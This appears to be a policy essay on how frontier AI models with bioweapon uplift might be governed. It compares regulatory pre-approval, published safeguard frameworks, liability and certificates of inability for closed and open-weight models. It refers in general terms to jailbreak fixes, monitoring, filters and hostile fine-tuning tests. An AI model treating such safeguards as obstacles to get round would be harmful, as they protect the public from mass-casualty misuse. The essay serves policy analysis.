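A company like Anthropic or OpenAI can't honestly certify that its strongest model is unable to help with known biological weapons. Its case that the model doesn't enable them depends on filters, monitoring and vetting, which it changes often. It may need to block a new jailbreak within hours, and requiring approval for each change would delay such fixes.

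Regulatory approval suits the first release of a model more capable than any the regulator has cleared. Between those releases, the company could follow a published framework that names its safeguards precisely, and outside assessors could check those safeguards. If the regulator treated similar models as the EU does, minor versions would not have to wait for approval. This arrangement would delay the company somewhat, but the regulator would make the most important decision instead of the people who profit from it.

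The strongest objection is that an administration could use approval to punish a company it dislikes, favor one in which it owns shares, or extract promises unrelated to weapons. The June directive shows how quickly a federal order can interrupt access to a major model. Written reasons, deadlines and court review would reduce this danger but not remove it, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

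The alternative to requiring a regulator's approval is to let the company decide whether to release its model and punish it afterwards if it decides wrongly. That is probably worse when the model could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon. Wrongly delaying a model costs money and slows some scientific progress, but the company can still release it later. The case for requiring approval weakens if the regulator can't explain its decisions or finish its reviews on time, so Congress should fund the reviewers before it makes their approval compulsory.

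### An open-weight developer

Nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights. A framework loses much of its value afterwards, because the developer can't keep a promise to monitor users or repair filters on copies it doesn't control. Strict liability would leave the company liable for as long as anyone kept the model, and an insurer would struggle to price that risk. A liability shield has the opposite problem, because it removes the financial risk while the developer can still choose not to publish.

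Approval before the weights are released is the best fit for a model that does well on the basic biology test. To get it, the developer would submit a worst-case study like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. A model that does less well on the test could be released with a certificate of inability that also covered modified copies.

The objection to this route is that regulators have more to fear from approving a model than from refusing one. If an official approves a model and a terrorist uses it, there will be hearings and resignations. Nobody complains about the vaccine that a university might have designed with a model the official refused. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore refuse whenever there is room for doubt, as there is with every strong open-weight model.

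The regulator could help by publicly committing in advance to approve any model that stays below a stated level of uplift after a specified amount of hostile training. An official who applied the rule correctly would then have a defense if something went wrong. Setting that level would be politically difficult, because the regulator would have to announce how much added risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should accept in return for open models.
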